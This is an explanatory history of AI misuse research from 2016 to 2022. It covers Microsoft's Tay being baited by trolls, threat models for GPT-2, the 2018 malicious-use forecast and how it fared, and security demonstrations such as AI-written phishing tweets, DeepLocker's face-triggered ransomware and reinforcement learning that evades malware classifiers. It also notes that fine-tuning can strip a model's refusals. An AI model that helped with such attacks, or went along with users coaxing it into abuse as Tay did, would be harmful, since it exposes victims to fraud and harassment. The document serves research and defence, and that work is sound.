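# AI misuse research before ChatGPT: security, policy and staged release, 2016 to 2022

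## Accidents, misuse and who studied each in 2016

AI misuse is the deliberate use or subversion of an artificial-intelligence system to harm other people. Examples include a spammer generating thousands of fake reviews and a prankster tricking a company's chatbot into insulting its customers. Research on misuse began well before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought AI text generators to a mass public. Between 2016 and 2022, most of it came from security researchers, policy teams, think tanks and the trust-and-safety staff who write and enforce online services' rules against abuse. Machine-learning researchers who worked on "AI safety" mostly studied accidents, which are harms that a system's designers did not intend and that need no hostile user.

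The two categories look easy to tell apart. A chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 is a harder case.

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit put the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March. They had designed it to write like a young American woman and to learn from the people who talked to it. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, users began getting it to post antisemitic and other abusive messages almost at once. One user suggested to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon posted the claim as fact. Microsoft deleted the worst posts and, when that was not enough, took the account offline less than 16 hours after launch.

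A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. That Friday Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in a blog post for what he called "unintended" tweets, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee also wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability, and that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. The company's own account therefore includes both an attack and a design failure.

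Users could get Tay to post abuse in at least two ways. Tay would repeat a sentence on request, so anyone could dictate a post. It also produced abuse that nobody had dictated. For example, when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues treat Tay as the standard case of low-skilled misuse and say that trolls in effect poisoned its dataset by feeding it bad examples to learn from. That explanation fits the undictated replies better than the dictated ones. Microsoft published few details of how Tay worked, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how many posts were dictated and how many were not.

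Tay's designers had prepared it for some sensitive subjects with safe, canned answers, including on the killing of Eric Garner by New York police in 2014. Microsoft also had experience with Xiaoice, a similar chatbot in China, which had held more than 40 million conversations apparently without a major incident. But the designers seem not to have estimated how hard a crowd of strangers would try to make Tay fail.

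### What *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left out

Three months after Tay, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which many later writers took as a standard list of safety problems. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system built and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where in the design process the error entered and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

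A cleaning robot can cause harm that nobody intends in at least three ways. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded for getting its mop across the room may knock over a vase, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own cameras. Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, as when the robot would have to ask the office staff about every stray object before throwing it out. Third, the objective may be fine but the learning may go wrong. The robot might experiment with mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or learn on factory floors and then use the same harsh chemicals in an office.

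Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but that their paper was about something else. Near the end they listed neighbouring topics and called research on all of them urgent. One was "abuse", which they defined as how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack or harm others. They cited six works under security and one under abuse, a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons with more than 20,000 signatures, which is a petition rather than research. They said they were not attempting a thorough survey, and a reference list is a crude measure, but it suggests that a well-read machine-learning researcher in 2016 had little technical literature on misuse to cite.

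A footnote in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses "security" for attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling a face-recognition camera, and "abuse" for attacks by a system that an adversary controls, such as a criminal training a "smart hacker" program to break into websites. Misuse in the broad sense covers both. Tay doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the trolls attacked a legitimate system but the harm fell largely on the people its posts insulted.

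The paper also noted that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk, a usage that mattered later. Taken literally, it would exclude what trolls did to Tay.

### One sentence, two causes

Suppose a chatbot on a social network posts a sentence claiming that a particular ethnic group spreads disease.

Readers of the post cannot tell whether the sentence resulted from an accident or from misuse. It was an accident caused by a faulty objective if the company trained the chatbot to attract as many replies as possible. Insults attract replies, so this training would strengthen whatever produces insults, and the chatbot could then write the sentence in answer to a harmless question. It was misuse if the company chose a sensible objective but a hostile user coaxed the chatbot into writing the same sentence in order to spread it.

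The engineers need to know whether a faulty objective or a hostile user caused the failure, because the repairs differ. They can fix a faulty objective by changing what they reward and training again, and a trial with ordinary users would probably have exposed the problem before launch. The company would learn little from such a trial about what a hostile user could do. To find that weakness, it has to recruit people to attack the chatbot, which security staff call red teaming. One repair will not be enough, because the user can look for another phrasing, so the company needs to maintain filters, logs and the power to ban accounts.

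*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft collaboration, draws a similar line between intentional failures, where an active adversary subverts the system, and unintentional ones, where the system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome. The intentional category covers an adversary who forces wrong classifications, extracts private training data or steals the algorithm. It has no obvious place for a fraudster whose text generator works perfectly, because from an engineer's point of view nothing has failed.

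Dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that writes convincing e-mails for a small business can also write them for a scammer, and no patch can remove the second ability without affecting the first.

Technical alignment, the research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers or users intend, does not resolve the difficulty either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system that follows its user's intentions will help a malicious user, while one that follows its developer's intentions may refuse, provided the developer anticipated malicious users.

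Dividing harms into accidents and misuse leaves some out. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that the accident framing assumes a benevolent designer, when companies sometimes knowingly harm other people. One of their examples is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. The exposure required no hostile user, and calling it an accident understates Netflix's responsibility. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still list misuse risks and accident risks under separate headings in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

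Defending against misuse starts with a threat model, an explicit account of who might attack, with what resources, how and why. Solaiman and colleagues wrote one for GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources, motivated by ideology or curiosity, who might tamper with a system's training data. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skill who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The highest tier was "advanced persistent threats", skilled and well-funded groups, often with state backing and long-term aims.

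The defence depends on the attacker. The OpenAI team placed Tay's trolls in the lowest group. They needed only a Twitter account, and a better-designed product might have stopped most of them. Attackers in the middle group often talk in public forums, where a developer can watch for plans and code. OpenAI judged that it could not devote significant resources to fighting the top group itself, and looked to governments, specialist firms and outside research partners to do it.

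### Language models, weights and fine-tuning

GPT-2 is a language model, and language models take up much of the misuse debate after 2018. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. (Strictly, it works with "tokens", which may be fragments of words.) After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "soup" a very low one. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the steps:

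P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a word, and the vertical bar means "given". To generate text, the program picks the next word according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats.

The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. Training software feeds the network enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million weights and the largest about 1.5 billion. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it.

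One way to alter a trained model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The model already handles grammar and has a good deal of general knowledge, so a modest collection of examples can adapt it to write radiology reports, poetry, scam letters or text in a particular author's style. Developers train later models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can undo those refusals, either through deliberate misuse or by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that harmless, commonly used datasets sometimes erode a model's safeguards.

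A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. After release, anyone can download, store and share it. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but they cannot delete copies on private disks. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. It also can no longer see what people do with the model, so it may never learn of an abuse, let alone trace one.

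The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues think the danger from the most capable open models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. However, a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back one it has published. With hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model from there, it can read logs, close accounts and change the safeguards for everyone at once.

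### Who worked on misuse in 2016

Research on AI misuse was split among several groups in 2016, with no single field responsible for it. The groups differed more in what they had the power to do than in what they worried about.

Computer security researchers had the most developed methods. They had been studying attacks on machine learning for years, and Amodei and colleagues cited a February 2016 paper on attacking deep-learning systems without access to their internals. A security researcher could demonstrate an attack, report it to the system's owner and propose a repair. The field kept growing, and by 2019 Siva Kumar and colleagues counted more than 200 papers in two years on adversarial attacks against algorithms and data. But most of this work aimed to protect AI systems from attackers, and the method depends on finding a flaw to report, which a dual-use model in good working order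 does not have.

National security think tanks came to the subject through their work on weapons. The Center for a New American Security in Washington, for instance, studied military autonomy. Its analysts could brief officials and propose rules for procurement or export, and they were used to reasoning about adversaries with budgets and plans. They did not help design commercial products like Tay.

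The institutes concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, were closer to the machine-learning researchers. Amodei and colleagues described the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford as studying how AI systems might learn human preferences, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley as studying very advanced AI at a more philosophical level. They wrote that neither had yet focused much on modern machine learning. These institutes could bring together people from different fields and set research agendas, but they could not compel a company to do anything. Their allies could fund research, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity with similar concerns, supported one of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*. The Oxford institute later helped to bring several of these groups together to work on misuse, for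 a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation worked through courts, legislatures and public campaigns, where they could contest surveillance and defend researchers who expose security flaws. In July 2016 the Foundation sued the US government over a copyright provision that put such researchers at legal risk. These groups also had reason to distrust some remedies for misuse, because a company allowed to monitor its users for abuse could also monitor them for other purposes.

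The platforms had the most immediate power. Twitter's rules for automated accounts allowed bots that posted amusing or useful material but forbade spam, and the company could suspend accounts that broke them. Its staff could also see patterns of behaviour across accounts that outside researchers could not. But a platform can act only on what people have already posted, and only on its own service. Twitter could have suspended Tay or the users who baited it, but only Microsoft could change how Tay responded to them.

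## Forecasting malicious use: the 2018 report and its record

On 19 and 20 February 2017, some of the groups that had been working on misuse separately met in Oxford for a workshop on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute chaired it with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a similar institute in Cambridge. A year later Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 100-page study of how people might use AI to harm others over the next five years. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions, as Cussins (2018) noted in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. The five-year period ended in February 2023, so the report's forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

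The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then participants split into groups to think up attacks and, in a second session, defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and other experts. The participant list in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* includes people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and many from the existential-risk institutes. Nobody on the list came from a police force, Facebook or Twitter, which may have affected the kinds of attack participants imagined.

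Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They counted as malicious any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, so they included repressive governments as well as criminals. They excluded indirect harms, such as mass unemployment, and harms that arise between parties with no malicious intent, as when competing developers skimp on safety or fast autonomous weapons drive a conflict out of control. They called these threats real and urgent but beyond their scope. They also distinguished their subject from AI safety research, which they described as concerned with unintended harm.

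### Six properties and three changes

Brundage and colleagues began with six properties of AI that matter for security.

1. AI is dual-use. A program that looks for flaws in software can serve an attacker or a defender.
2. AI systems are often efficient and scalable. Once trained, they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies let them do it many more times.
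3. They can exceed human abilities at particular tasks.
4. They can make an attacker more anonymous and more distant from the victim. An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the person it kills.
5. They spread quickly. Researchers publish papers and code, and others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks.
6. They have weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to fix. A few altered pixels, for instance, can make a program misread a stop sign.

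The authors predicted three changes based on these properties. First, existing threats would expand. Cheap systems that are easy to copy would let more people attack, let them attack more often, and make more targets worth attacking. Anonymity and distance might also make some people more willing to attack. Second, new threats would appear, some because AI can do things no person could, such as steering every drone in a swarm, and some because attackers could target the AI systems that defenders use. Third, the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

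The derivation is sensible, but it gives only the direction of each change, not its size. The authors also made all three predictions conditional on nobody developing adequate defences.

They then applied the scheme to three domains. The first, digital security, covers attacks on computer systems. In one imagined scenario, an administrator named Jackie opens a brochure for model trains, which an AI system has chosen as bait after studying her online profile, and malware in the brochure steals her password. The second, physical security, covers attacks on people and infrastructure. Its scenario uses a cleaning robot, the same example Amodei and colleagues had used to illustrate accidents. The robot enters a German ministry alongside the ministry's own robots, sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, and detonates a bomb. Investigators trace the robot to a cash sale in a Potsdam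 office-supply shop and get no further.

Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and deception. In the report's scenario, a man named Avinash posts angry rants about corruption and orders materials for a protest sign. The next day, a police officer tells him that a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a threat.

In early 2018, the authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. The offensive uses they could cite were experiments by security researchers, such as a system from the firm ZeroFox that wrote tailored phishing tweets.

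### When a target becomes worth attacking

The strongest part of the report is its argument that AI would weaken the trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness. A phishing message, for example, tries to trick its recipient into giving up information or money by looking trustworthy. Generic phishing reaches millions of people but fools very few. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to the recipient, works better, but somebody has to choose the target, research their contacts and write something plausible. Brundage and colleagues argued that AI would do some of this skilled work.

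They gave no figures, but simple arithmetic shows how the argument works. Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the probability that it succeeds and V the amount the attacker gains from a success. An attempt pays, on average, when

p × V > c, or equivalently V > c / p

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manual attack costs $50 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time. The target must be worth at least $50 / 0.1 = $500 for the attacker to break even. If software cuts the cost to $1 per attempt and the success rate stays the same, the target only has to be worth $1 / 0.1 = $10.

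The lower threshold matters because many more people have a little to steal than have a lot. Suppose 1,000 people are worth $1,000 each to an attacker and a million people are worth $100 each. Working by hand, the attacker expects to make $50,000 from the smaller group and ignores the larger one, since each attempt on it would lose $40 on average. With the software, the attacker expects to make $99,000 from the smaller group and $9 million from the larger one. Nearly all the new victims are people who previously had too little money to be worth attacking.

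The software does not have to write as well as a person. At $1 an attempt, it would break even on a $500 target if it succeeded only 0.2% of the time, one-fiftieth as often as the human. The report's point about efficiency therefore does not depend on its separate point about AI exceeding human abilities.

But other costs can reduce the effect. Suppose that collecting and laundering the money costs $100 per success, however the attacker wrote the message. The thresholds become $600 by hand and $110 with software, so automation lowers the threshold by a factor of about five rather than fifty. A criminal whose main difficulty is moving money gains much less from a better writing tool than the simpler calculation implies.

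Brundage and colleagues also considered who would be protected. Governments and large companies have the most to lose and can pay for new defences as they appear. Small firms, poorer states and individuals have to wait until somebody builds them into widely used products. By the arithmetic above, these are also the targets that become worth attacking with automation.

### What the authors asked for

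The authors made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. Both groups should borrow practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, especially computer security. The discussion should include more people, such as businesses, ethicists and the general public.

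The first two came from a worry that workshop participants had raised. Officials who did not understand the technology might write bad rules, and researchers who feared bad rules or a tarnished reputation might avoid the subject, leaving the officials no better informed.

Brundage and colleagues added four priority areas for research:

- Learning from cybersecurity. This area included red teaming, confidential reporting of flaws in AI systems, mathematical proof that a system has certain properties, and hardware with security features built in.
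- Openness in publishing. They asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and whether hosted access could spread a capability widely with less risk of misuse.
- A culture of responsibility, through education, ethical standards and protection for whistleblowers.
- Technical and policy solutions, such as privacy protection and monitoring of the hardware, data and talent that go into AI.

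These were mostly questions. The report was presented as exploratory, and its stated aim was to draw attention to possible measures rather than make specific proposals that might not be viable. That was honest, but it gave a minister or laboratory director who agreed with all of it little to do beyond further discussion. Red teaming was the main exception, since the participants already considered it clearly valuable and any developer could start doing it.

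### A ranking and a search

Two later teams also studied malicious uses of AI, but with different methods. In *AI-enabled future crime*, Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020) ranked threats that the Oxford group had only listed. They brought 31 people to a two-day workshop at University College London in February 2019. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector, including the police and the National Crime Agency, and seven from private companies. The ranking covered the next 15 years, and its examples came from research papers, news and fiction.

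Small groups rated each crime on four scales: the harm it would do, the profit or other benefit to the criminal, how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to stop. They wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid whose columns held one, two, three, four, three, two and one notes. This forced them to pick out the extremes and spared them from arguing over the middle. The researchers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores, put the four scales on a common footing, and gave each crime an overall score:

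min(achievability + difficulty of stopping it, harm + profit)

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for how bad it would be. A crime's score is the smaller of the two, so it ranks high only if both are high. In an invented example, a catastrophic but nearly impossible crime with sums of −2 and +3 scores −2, which ranks it below a moderate crime with sums of +1 and +1.

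Six crimes reached the top group. Fake audio and video used to impersonate people came first overall. The others were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Small burglar robots that climb through letterboxes ranked low, as did forged art. (The paper's abstract counts 18 categories, but the text describes 20, the number that the university also gave in its press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).)

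A "high" ranking means only "higher than the rest", because the grid forces some crimes to the top whether or not any of them is likely. Caldwell and colleagues admitted that the four scales were imprecise and that they had no firm basis for weighting them. They also thought that the news had influenced the delegates. During the workshop, a story broke about a text generator that its makers considered too dangerous to release, which strengthened the case that AI-written fake news was achievable. Delegates also tended to rate crimes against individuals lower. They put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group because it could not operate at scale, though they did not doubt the damage it does to its victims.

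Police and industry researchers took the more direct approach of looking for criminals already using AI. Trend Micro, a security company, worked with UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, on *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNICRI (2020) announced on 19 November 2020. The report separated "uses", where criminals employ AI as a tool, from "abuses", where they attack somebody else's AI system, and kept documented cases apart from speculation.

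The researchers first searched VirusTotal, an online collection of suspicious files, for malware containing traces of three popular machine-learning toolkits. The early hits were all false alarms, and a refined search found nothing. They then checked Trend Micro's own records for malware that connected to the AI services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies, and again found nothing.

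They acknowledged that this could not prove that no such malware existed. The method also looked only for AI running inside malware or called by it, a limitation that matters more in hindsight. It would miss a criminal who used AI to write an e-mail or a piece of code, because the finished product contains no AI toolkit.

Underground forums gave better evidence of criminal interest in AI. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol found sellers renting out a program that solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, for 4,000 roubles a week, then about $54. Other users offered bots that imitated human listeners on Spotify to collect royalties, or asked for help with software that aims automatically in video games. One asked how to use an automated hacking tool. The researchers said the number of such discussions was not yet significant. Criminal interest in AI in 2020 seems to have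 been real but small, and mostly about petty fraud rather than attacks like the exploding cleaning robot imagined in the 2018 report.

Some of the predictions in their speculative chapter have held up. They suggested that GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI had released that June, might have as much impact as "the next deepfake". They expected criminals to use such systems for phishing in less common languages, and people with little technical skill to produce working code from plain descriptions. They also pointed out that a scammer could save most of the labour by using software to handle the first three e-mails and pick out the gullible, then having a person take over.

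### Objections to the 2018 forecast

The fictional scenarios were the easiest part of the 2018 report to attack and remember. Within days, The Guardian's *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (2018) opened with the cleaning robot scenario. Brundage and colleagues had tried to prevent this by writing that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts, that some might not be technically possible within five years, and that others might never happen even if they were possible.

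Publicity weakened these caveats. *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's launch announcement, gave the experts' forecast as rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse "during the next decade". In it, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of the next five to ten years. The forecast could be graded more generously against these later deadlines, but the five years given in the published report are the fairer standard.

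A more serious problem is that the report gave no probabilities. Suppose it had put a 70% chance on police in three countries documenting frauds with cloned voices by February 2023. The Brier score, a common way to grade such a forecast, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The penalty would be 0.09 if police had documented the frauds and 0.49 if they had not, and the average over many forecasts would show how well the forecasters judged their uncertainty. Without probabilities, a reader can only check whether something resembling the scenario took place.

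The 2018 report said that confident long-term prediction was impossible and that its 26 authors still disagreed about a good deal. They could have expressed this uncertainty as probabilities, and a table of their differing estimates would have been more informative than a consensus that many things might happen. The only numerical forecast in the digital chapter came from a 2017 survey at Black Hat, a security conference, where 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months.

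Brundage and colleagues considered what defenders stood to gain, so criticism that the report has too little on this is only partly fair. They listed existing defences in every domain, and noted that AI already filtered spam and detected malware and that a central service such as Google's spam filter protects many people at once. They expected defenders to win where the solution was visible, needed little coordination and suited existing incentives. They thought it would be harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking.

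The report does not estimate how much attackers would gain on balance once defenses also improved. In the phishing example, a filter that stops nine in ten of the $1 messages cuts the success rate from 10% to 1% and raises the minimum value of a worthwhile target from $10 to $100. Better filters might or might not undo most of the attacker's gain, and the report gives no basis for guessing which.

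### How the forecasts turned out

The best recent check on the 2018 report's forecasts is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, read alongside the 2020 police and industry search. In the table, "late" means that good evidence appears only after February 2023.

| Forecast in 2018 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Realistic fake audio and video of real people | Borne out |
| Doubt cast on genuine recordings | Borne out |
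| Tailored scams, and tools that let unskilled people attack | Borne out, probably late |
| AI that finds software flaws and helps with hacking | Borne out, probably late |
| Automated influence campaigns on a large scale | Late, and still limited in early 2026 |
| Criminals or terrorists using robots or swarms that select their own victims | Not seen |
| Attacks in general becoming more effective and harder to trace | Too vague to score |
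| Malicious use growing as AI use grows | Too vague to score |

Face-swapped pornographic videos, known as "deepfakes", spread on Reddit in late 2017, while the 2018 report was still being written. Other malicious uses took longer to appear, and in 2020 Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol found surprisingly few. By 2026 fraudsters and scammers were increasingly using deepfakes, according to a summary of the safety report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Many of the tools were free or cheap, needed no expertise and allowed anonymous use, which are nearly the same properties that the 2018 report had started from.

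The authors had also warned that convincing forgeries would make it easier to dismiss real evidence. An example came from Gabon within a year. President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months when a video of him appeared in late 2018. The video was probably genuine, but many people took it for a deepfake that concealed his illness or death. Soldiers then attempted a coup. Doubt about the video did not necessarily cause the attempt, since the president's long absence had already fed rumours.

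The forecasts about cybercrime came true, but probably later than predicted. Three years after the Black Hat survey, the search for AI in malware had found none, and in 2020 the forums were offering puzzle-solvers and Spotify bots. By early 2026, the safety report cited strong evidence that both criminal groups and state-backed attackers were using AI, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, and that underground markets were selling ready-made AI tools to people with little skill.

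None of these sources gives an exact date for the change. "Late" is a judgement based on the 2020 search, which found nothing, and on ChatGPT's release only three months before the deadline.

The safety report concluded in February 2026 that fully autonomous attacks remained limited, because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps without people. According to TechInformed, the failures it described included issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of an operation and failing to recover from simple errors. AI has improved quickly since, so this is weak evidence about attacks at the end of 2026. It is also weak evidence against the forecast by Brundage and colleagues, who expected AI hacking tools to outperform people only eventually and perhaps "not for some time".

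On propaganda, the 2018 report envisaged personalised messages to voters in swing districts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-generated content could change people's beliefs in experiments as effectively as content written by people. Its use for manipulation in the real world was documented but not yet widespread. The technical part of the 2018 forecast has come true more fully than the political part.

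The forecasts of physical attacks have the weakest record. In 2020 Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol still treated small face-recognising drones with explosives as a future danger, and the misuse categories that ASIS International lists from the 2026 safety report are deepfakes, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical risks. Such drones may be missing from that list because the report covers general-purpose AI, which could exclude a drone with a narrow face-recognition program. Armed groups such as the Islamic State were already attacking with drones before 2018, but people flew them.

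The forecast about state surveillance is difficult to grade because such surveillance was already under way when the authors wrote the report, and they said that some of their scenarios were already happening in limited form. By 2020 Moscow had a live system that picked faces out of crowds and compared them with a police database. This shows that the capability existed, but not how often the authorities used it against dissidents.

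One notable omission is non-consensual sexual imagery. Brundage and colleagues discussed the pornographic deepfakes of 2017 mainly as an early sign that people would stop believing what they saw, and said little about the women whose faces appeared in them. Their scenario for fake video concerned heads of state. Caldwell and colleagues do not include such imagery among their 20 crimes either. Yet in 2020 it was the main malicious use of deepfakes that Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol could find, and the 2026 safety report lists it among the well-documented harms, alongside scams, fraud and blackmail. Both workshops were looking for attacks on institutions or large numbers of people, whereas this harm fell on individuals, most of whom had no public role in security. The 2018 scenarios also omit AI helping somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, a risk that had its own place in the safety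 report by 2026.

The vague forecasts are hard to test for different reasons. "More effective" and "harder to trace" need a baseline, which the report doesn't give. The prediction that malicious use would grow alongside AI use in general could hardly have been wrong, since criminals adopt most useful technologies, as the report notes of electricity and computer networks.

It is also unsettled whether AI has weakened the trade-off between the scale and effectiveness of attacks. The safety report found only limited systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-generated scams and similar content. According to Black Hat MEA, the report also could not determine whether AI had increased the overall scale or severity of cyberattacks, because it is hard to show what caused a rise. Counting the attacks that involved AI would not answer the question, since some of those attackers would have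 struck anyway. If the trade-off has weakened, as Brundage and colleagues expected, police fraud records should show tailored scams reaching people with less money to lose, and in languages that criminals used to ignore.

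## Security researchers' demonstrations of AI-assisted attacks

Security researchers build working versions, called proofs of concept, of attacks that nobody has yet seen. They measure how well the attacks work, tell defenders what they found, and publish a paper or give a conference talk. IBM Research (2018) defended this practice by comparing it to medicine, where somebody has to examine the virus to create the vaccine.

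Between 2016 and 2021, several teams of security researchers demonstrated AI-assisted attacks. They showed convincingly that certain attacks were possible, but their evidence that AI made the attacks more effective was much weaker, usually because they had few targets or nothing to compare the results with.

### Phishing by tweet

John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the security firm ZeroFox, built SNAP_R, a phishing program that Brundage and colleagues later cited. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (2016), they called it the first to automate spear phishing on Twitter from start to finish. The program picked out users who seemed valuable or easy to fool, found a topic in their recent posts, and sent each of them a tweet containing a link. They counted a click as a success.

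The text generators were crude by later standards. One was a Markov model, which chooses each word based only on the word before it. The other was an early kind of neural network that could use more of the sentence. Twitter suited both because its users wrote short posts, tolerated broken English and were used to shortened links that hid their destination. An earlier program by another researcher had written whole e-mails to 41 suspected phishers, and only 2 responded.

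In tests on 90 Twitter users, Seymour and Tully reported a success rate of between 30% and 66%. They compared this with 5–14% for mass phishing and 45% for large-scale spear phishing by hand, but those figures came from other people's studies of different victims, and two of those studies were ten years old. Seymour and Tully had no control group, so the clicks might have come from the writing, the timing, the habits of Twitter users or the program's selection of gullible targets. They could have measured the effect of the machine-written text by randomly sending each of their chosen users a machine-written tweet, a generic tweet or a tweet written by a person.

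With a sample of 90 people, chance alone would move the result by about ten percentage points either way, much less than the gap between 30% and 66%. The paper does not explain the gap. The day after the researchers presented the system at Black Hat, McGill University's *The New Spam* (2016) gave the rate simply as 40%.

### Hidden and disguised malware

Some malware attacks only chosen targets. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, looked for industrial control systems from one manufacturer. It didn't need AI, but such programs contain a rule that describes the target, and a skilled analyst can find that rule.

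IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), a talk at Black Hat, described malware that used a neural network to hide what would trigger it. The IBM team hid well-known ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, inside a video-conferencing application. They trained the network to recognise one person's face and used its output as the key that unlocked the ransomware. The application worked normally for everybody else. An analyst who took it apart would have great difficulty working out whom the malware targeted or what it would do.

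In its announcement, IBM said that the ransomware evaded antivirus programs and sandboxes, the isolated systems in which analysts run suspicious files. It did not say how many products it had tested, how often a stranger's face would trigger the attack, or how often the program would fail to recognise its victim. The announcement also did not compare DeepLocker with the same ransomware hidden behind an ordinary trigger. It therefore showed that the design could work, but not how much the neural network improved on older techniques.

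IBM Research acknowledged that nobody had seen this class of malware in the wild, but said its researchers would not be surprised if attackers were already using it. Two years later, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol looked for such malware and found none.

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), from the security company Endgame and the University of Virginia, took much more care over measurement. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, they attacked a classifier, a program that sorts files into malicious and harmless. They had trained it on 100,000 files, and it caught about 90% of malware and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless files.

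Their attacking program learned by trial and error. It could make up to ten changes to a malicious Windows file, all intended to leave the file working, and received a reward whenever the classifier passed the result as harmless. The classifier returned only "malicious" or "harmless", roughly what a real outsider would see. As a control, the researchers also made changes at random. They tested both methods on 200 new files of each type, excluding any that the classifier had missed from the start.

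| Type of malware | Evasion by the trained program | Evasion by random changes |
|---|---|---|
| General collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a family of viruses | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, a type of adware | 19% | 18% |

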